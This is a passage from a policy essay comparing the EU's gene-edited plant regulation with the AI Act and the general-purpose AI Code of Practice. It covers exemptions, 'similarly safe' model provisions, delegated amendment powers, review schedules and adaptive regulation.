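Unlike a breeder seeking category 1 status, a provider can exempt an AI system from the high-risk tier without first having an authority confirm its decision. The provider writes down its reasons and registers the system, and an authority may ask to see the reasons.

AI regulators could copy the plant law's confirmation step, but that step depends on the kind of test the law uses. An authority can check a plant within weeks because it does not have to judge risk. An AI provider has to judge whether a risk is significant, which is closer to what the public cares about but much harder for an outsider to verify quickly. To require prior confirmation for AI, lawmakers would have to either accept a cruder test or give authorities far more staff and time.

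A simple improvement would be to let others object to a classification, as member states can under the plant law. The EU database already lists systems that providers have exempted. A short waiting period after registration, during which national authorities could challenge the classification, would make risk hacking harder without requiring a full review of every system. This would work only if the simplified entries still contained enough detail for authorities to spot doubtful cases.

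### No conventional AI

Critics dispute how closely category 1 plants resemble conventional ones, but everyone agrees that conventional plants are numerous and that people have long grown and eaten them.

AI has no obvious counterpart to conventionally bred plants. Conventional software has a long record, but it usually follows rules that a programmer wrote, so its record is weak evidence about systems that learn their behaviour from data. Human workers are another possible baseline, since many AI systems take over their tasks. A hiring tool could be held to the error rate of human recruiters, for example. But a similar average error rate would not mean a similar risk, because one tool may screen applicants for thousands of employers and would then repeat the same mistake across a person's applications.

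Regulators also have no settled way to tell when two AI systems are alike. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) shows that the AI Act has a rule for when a changed system counts as new, but no test for whether two systems on the market at the same time count as the same. Under that rule, a high-risk system becomes a new system and needs a new assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification" that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. The plant law has a comparable rule, since further editing of a category 1 plant requires a new verification.

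Ferrario illustrates the gap with two airports that buy face-recognition systems from one vendor. Both systems use the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. Officials consider them the same product because passengers have to queue anyway, but the vendor disagrees. Ferrario proposes treating two systems as identical if they have the same function, must meet the same requirements for trustworthy operation and meet them to the same degree. That would make the dispute more orderly, but somebody would still have to decide whether speed is one of the requirements.

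EU law on medical devices offers a more modest precedent. A manufacturer may use clinical data from another company's device if it can show that the two are technically, biologically and clinically similar and has sufficient access to the other device's data. Ferrario finds these criteria too vague to settle whether two AI systems are the same. Still, the new device is compared with one that has clinical evidence, and similarity saves the manufacturer from repeating tests but does not exempt the new device from the law.

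### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The nearest thing to this in EU rules for general-purpose AI is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the code must normally have independent outside experts evaluate such a model. They may skip this step if they demonstrate that the model is "similarly safe" to another one already shown to comply with the code, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The comparison relies partly on scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

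The developer of a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. These concessions are smaller than the one that comes with category 1 status, which removes the GMO risk assessment altogether. But a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging" and said it was one reason the code concentrates on the most advanced models.

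The provision has a clear advantage over category 1 because its reference point is a particular model that has been through the code's process, whereas most conventional plants go through no assessment. It also compares how models perform rather than counting the changes between them, which matters because a small change to a model, like a small change to a genome, can have large effects.

Its reference point is also much newer. Slow or rare harms from a model that complied with the code last year have had little time to appear, and compliance shows that the company followed a procedure, not that the model proved safe in use. Benchmarks are also a weak measure of similarity. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmark tasks often differ from the work people give models, and that the same model can behave very differently after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose.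 Two models with equal scores may therefore pose different risks.

### Could a light tier work for AI?

Minor updates are the best case for a light tier. Developers release many versions of a model, and some differ little from a predecessor that outside experts have already examined. Qualified evaluators are so scarce that the code excuses companies that cannot find one from outside evaluation. Re-examining a near-copy leaves these evaluators less time for models with new abilities. Lawmakers could limit how far an update may depart from its reference model and, borrowing from the plant law, have an authority confirm within a fixed period that the update meets those limits.

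Experience could also justify lighter rules. In 2011, after its regulator had supervised gene technology for a decade, Australia reclassified certain genetically modified cell therapies, without having to claim that they were equivalent to something conventional. Many clinical trials no longer needed a licence, only a review by an institution's own biosafety committee. Yusoff reports that experts credit the change with attracting trials to the country.

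However, safety would depend far more on the similarity test for AI than it does for plants. If Annex I misses an important difference, the plant is still subject to the food, seed and environmental laws that cover every other plant. If a similarity test for AI misses one, the model may have an ability that no earlier model had, and millions of people may be using it within days. Companies would also have a strong incentive to tune their models to the benchmarks that decide the tier. And if each update were compared only with the one before, a series of small changes could produce a model very different from the one that experts examined.

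The case against a broad tier for AI that counts as equivalent to something ordinary seems decisive, because no ordinary AI has a long enough record. The case is much weaker against a light tier for close variants of a model that has itself been fully evaluated. Such a tier could work if every variant were measured against the original model and an authority, not the developer, confirmed the result before release. It should also exempt developers only from tests that the original's results can reasonably replace. A variant with new tools or access to new kinds of data would need new tests of what those additions allow it to do, even if its benchmark scores had not changed.

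## How the rules can change as the technology changes

Annex I's limit of 20 genetic changes and the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations reflect what lawmakers knew when they set them, and that knowledge can become outdated. CRISPR appeared eleven years after the 2001 GMO directive, and separate rules for edited plants will apply only from 2028. The NGT regulation and the AI Act therefore let the Commission change some details without the full legislative process.

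### Amending the limits for category 1

The Commission may amend Annex I by delegated act, but Article 5(3) requires it to base any amendment on advances in knowledge about the genetic changes that occur in nature or through conventional breeding. Recital 53 adds that these advances must come after the regulation's adoption. The Commission therefore probably could not change the limits just because it came to agree with ANSES's 2024 criticisms.

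Suppose new studies found that insertions of 40 new nucleotides were common in conventionally bred maize, and the Commission wanted to raise the limit from 20 to 40. It would have to:

1. Publish a report, with an up-to-date literature review, showing that Annex I no longer reflects what nature or conventional breeding can produce.
2. Show in the same report that plants within the new limit would remain similar to conventional ones, both in their genetic changes and in their potential risk.
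3. Take account of any relevant new opinion from EFSA and consult experts chosen by the member states.
4. Notify Parliament and Council, which then have two months to object, or four if either extends the period.

Under the second step, the Commission must make an argument about risk to change the criteria. Risk plays no other role in this part of the law. The requirement is a sensible safeguard, although the article does not explain how to measure whether potential risks are similar.

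Article 5(3) allows the limits to be tightened or loosened, but research will probably favour loosening them. A new study can easily add to the list of changes observed in conventional plants, but it can hardly show that a change already observed does not occur. If breeders get better at combining mutations, the Commission's original reason for setting the limit at 20 will also weaken.

The Commission can amend Annex I to reflect progress in conventional breeding and in knowledge of natural mutation, but not in response to evidence of harm. Critics worry about progress in gene editing, but if AI tools helped breeders design 20 edits with much stronger effects, the Commission would have no grounds to tighten Annex I, because conventional breeding would not have changed. If a category 1 plant damaged the environment, authorities could take emergency measures against that plant, but only legislators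 could change the criteria in response.

### Who can stop an amendment

The Commission holds this power for five years from 16 July 2026. The power renews automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before a period ends. Either institution can revoke it at any time, though amendments already in force would stand.

Blocking an amendment to Annex I in the Council is harder than blocking the plant law itself would have been. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object to a delegated act, and the Council needs a qualified majority. The nine states that voted against the law or abstained represent about 33.4% of the EU's population, which was almost enough to block it because the law needed the support of states representing 65%. To block an amendment, opponents would need states representing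 65% of the population to vote against it.

The regulation gives the Commission two other powers to adopt delegated acts. Article 23(8) covers Annex IV, which lists the traits that qualify category 2 plants for a faster assessment, and Article 25 covers the information that breeders must submit. None of the three powers extends to the excluded traits in Annex II. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), by Alexandra Molitorisová and Aleksandra Hubar-Kołodziejczyk, says that the Commission can add or remove excluded traits by delegated act, but the regulation's text does not support this. The mistake may come from Annex IV, which has its own list of excluded traits that also includes herbicide tolerance.

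If a court held that an insecticidal molecule newly designed with AI was not "known", only Parliament and the Council could extend the exclusions in Annex II to cover it. The Commission must monitor the effects of those exclusions, but it can only propose a change.

### When the reviews will come

Article 32 requires the Commission to report regularly on how the regulation is working. The first report is due between three and seven years after the first decision on an NGT plant, and further reports are due every five years after that. The Commission must also carry out a fuller evaluation two to three years after the first report, and propose new legislation if appropriate.

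The regulation applies from 17 July 2028, and an undisputed verification takes about eleven weeks, so the first decision could come in October 2028. The first report would then be due between late 2031 and late 2035, and the evaluation between late 2033 and late 2038. Parliament and the Council must decide by April 2031 whether to let the Commission's power to amend Annex I renew automatically, so even on the fastest schedule they will have to decide before they see the first report.

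Legislators chose the long wait to gather enough data, which is reasonable for crops that take years to breed and sell, but the same wait would be far too long for AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long the software tasks that a model completes half the time would take a skilled human. In 2025 it found that this length was doubling about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Three years at that pace would mean ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. The trend may not last that long, but a first review after three to seven years would probably describe models that nobody uses any more.

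A legal deadline does not guarantee that the Commission will report. According to Verfassungsblog, it did not fulfil its reporting duty under the 2001 directive.

The reports may also contain little evidence about category 1. The legislators want close monitoring of the plants' intended and unintended effects, and the Commission must set up a monitoring programme with indicators by July 2028. But category 1 plants come without the monitoring plans, detection methods and food labels that would make this easy, so the programme will have to draw on seed records, inspections and published studies. If people developed a new allergy after eating a category 1 food, researchers would struggle to find out who had eaten it. A light tier for AI models should therefore keep incident reporting even if it drops some pre-release tests, because regulators would otherwise lose the evidence they need to judge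 whether the tier was a mistake.

### How the AI Act can change

The Commission has broader powers to amend the AI Act. The table compares the two most relevant powers, as adopted in 2024, with Article 5(3) of the plant law.

| | What the Commission can change | Permitted reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plant law, Article 5(3) | Limits on genetic changes in category 1 | New knowledge of nature or conventional breeding |
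| AI Act, Article 7 | High-risk uses, within the eight areas of Annex III | To add a use: risk at least equal to that of uses already listed. To remove one: no significant risk any more, and no loss of overall protection |
| AI Act, Article 51(3) | The computation threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators that supplement it | Technical developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware |

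Article 7 and the plant law both rely on equivalence, but for opposite purposes. The Commission can add an AI use to the high-risk tier by showing that it is as dangerous as a use already there, whereas a breeder can remove a plant from GMO law by showing that its DNA is similar to that of plants outside that law. Article 7 is the safer use of equivalence because it compares harm, which is what matters, and because a mistaken comparison adds duties instead of removing them. However, the Commission will find risk harder to compare than DNA.

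Article 51(3) is looser, and the developments it covers can push the threshold up or down. Better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware brings more models above the threshold, which creates pressure to raise it, but a model that was dangerous at 10^25 operations does not become safer because other companies start using more. The baseline for plants can also drift as breeding improves, but the Commission must at least show that potential risk remains similar before it loosens Annex I. Lawmakers could add the same requirement to Article 51(3).

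The AI Act also has a faster review cycle. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the high-risk list and the list of banned practices need changing. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also consider broader changes, such as new areas for the high-risk list.

The European Commission has adopted the first of the yearly reports. A Portuguese government notice, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), announced it on 5 June 2026. That was some 22 months after the Act entered into force, although the reports are due every year. The Commission is only required to assess whether changes are needed, and it may conclude that none are.

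The Act's biggest changes so far came through ordinary legislation. The Commission announced plans to revise the Act in autumn 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted the digital omnibus on 8 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text. The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties and added new bans. The Commission could not have made either of these changes under Article 7 or Article 51(3). The omnibus took less than a year, while the plant law took almost three. Ordinary legislation can be quick when governments and companies want the change, so the case for delegated powers is strongest for changes that few powerful groups ask for.

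### Broad rules or adjustable ones

One way to keep a law up to date is to avoid naming any technology in it. Lawmakers describe an effect or a use, and courts apply the description to new inventions. The EU followed this principle, known as technology neutrality, when it defined AI broadly and based most of the AI Act's duties on uses. France, Germany and Italy later argued that separate tiers for general-purpose models would violate that principle.

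Schrepel (2026) argues in *Adaptive Regulation* that broad wording is not enough. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act assumed that each system had a particular purpose. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could help with a medical diagnosis, write a poem or produce software, so one model fell into several risk tiers at once. Lawmakers added a chapter for such models, which was easy only because they had not yet adopted the Act. The final Act gives the Commission no delegated power to make a change that large.

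The 2001 GMO directive supports Schrepel's argument, which mentions biotechnology only in passing. The directive's definition of a GMO was broad enough to cover CRISPR, but that did not make its duties suitable for edited crops.

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) instead proposes keeping core definitions and fundamental rights stable, with only legislators able to change them, and making technical rules, such as computation limits and risk assessment methods, easier to adjust. Regulators would collect data continuously, and certain measurements, such as a set number of harmful incidents, would automatically start a review.

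Schrepel compared eight of the EU's digital laws on 14 criteria to see how far the EU is from this. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor production, had well-defined indicators to guide their revision. Only the Commission could start a revision of any of the eight. Schrepel suggests that states representing at least 35% of the EU's population should be able to demand a review. The nine states that did not support the plant law would have fallen just short of that threshold.

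The plant law already partly resembles this design, because Annex I can be adjusted but the definition of an NGT plant cannot. But the law has no automatic trigger, and only the Commission can propose a change to the limits.

Other supporters of adaptable rules put more weight on how regulators learn. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser write that when steam trains were new, authorities feared passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. AI regulators could also be worrying about the wrong things, so Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want them to keep gathering evidence and to treat revising the rules as normal. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) points to parts of the AI Act that could supply such evidence, including regulatory sandboxes,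 where companies test systems under an authority's supervision.

The history of gene technology, which Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser do not discuss, suggests that intending to learn is not enough. Verfassungsblog cites a 1992 letter in which the European consumers' organisation BEUC told the Commission that some GMOs could get a faster procedure once regulators had gained experience with assessments. The EU adopted a faster procedure 34 years later. Nobody had set a date or said how much experience would be enough.

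Regulators cannot rely only on learning from experience, because some harms are too severe to learn from after the fact. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), published by George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, since regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. For extreme risks, it advises regulators to specify the possible disasters in advance and plan for them with scenarios. It also warns that companies may respond to a rule by getting around it. Its introduction, which covers technologies "from climate to AI", does not mention gene technology.

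This limit applies more strongly to AI than to category 1 plants. A harmful crop usually spreads over several growing seasons, which gives authorities some time to react, while a company can release a model to millions of people in a day. Adjustable rules suit the details of AI testing, but they cannot replace precautions against irreversible harms.

### Uncertainty, lobbying and democratic control

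Companies need to know which rules will apply when they finish a product. A breeder may spend years on a plant that fits Annex I, and the Commission may tighten the limits before the plant is ready. Article 5(3) also does not specify what would happen to plants that already had category 1 status. Schrepel replies that legal certainty requires clear obligations, not permanent ones, and that companies can plan if they know when and why rules may change. The article compares such rules to traffic lights in Amsterdam that respond to waiting cyclists and have accident rates no higher than those at lights with fixed timing.

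Breeders and AI developers invest long before they know the result, so they can lose money if the rules change in the meantime. A transition period would solve much of this problem. For example, a lower computation threshold could apply only to training that starts after a set date, unless a model posed an urgent danger.

Frequent changes are also harder on small companies, which often have no legal department. Schrepel answers that outdated rules cost them money too, and that an adjustable law can remove duties that prove unnecessary. Simpler reporting forms and longer deadlines could reduce the burden further.

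Lobbying is a more serious problem. Few people follow changes to a technical annex, and those who do often work for the companies affected. In *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, Schrepel calls the process for delegated acts slow and often politicised, and proposes revising the law when incidents or small companies' compliance costs pass a set level. Automatic triggers like these would not remove companies' influence, because companies would supply much of the data and would gain by reporting few incidents and high costs. Regulators would need a way to audit the figures.

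Ordinary legislation can also be subject to political pressure. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser write that the Trump administration apparently put significant pressure on the EU before the Commission decided to revise the AI Act. A published scientific report, like the one Article 5(3) requires, at least gives opponents specific claims to check. Lawmakers could require one for every change to the AI Act's threshold.

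Delegated acts also weaken democratic control, because Parliament and the Council can reject them but cannot amend them. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), which favours flexible rules, accepts that insufficient oversight is one of their risks. The limits in Annex I decide whether a plant needs a GMO risk assessment at all, which casts doubt on the usual defence that the Commission may change only non-essential parts of a law. EFSA's own experts called the choice of 20 changes a risk management decision. Scientific evidence on how many mutations occur in conventional plants cannot settle how much uncertainty the public should accept.

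The same is true of a computation threshold for AI. The Commission needs to be able to adjust it faster than legislators usually act, but this power should not renew automatically. Parliament and the Council could vote every few years on whether to extend it, after the Commission publishes an assessment of how the threshold has worked.
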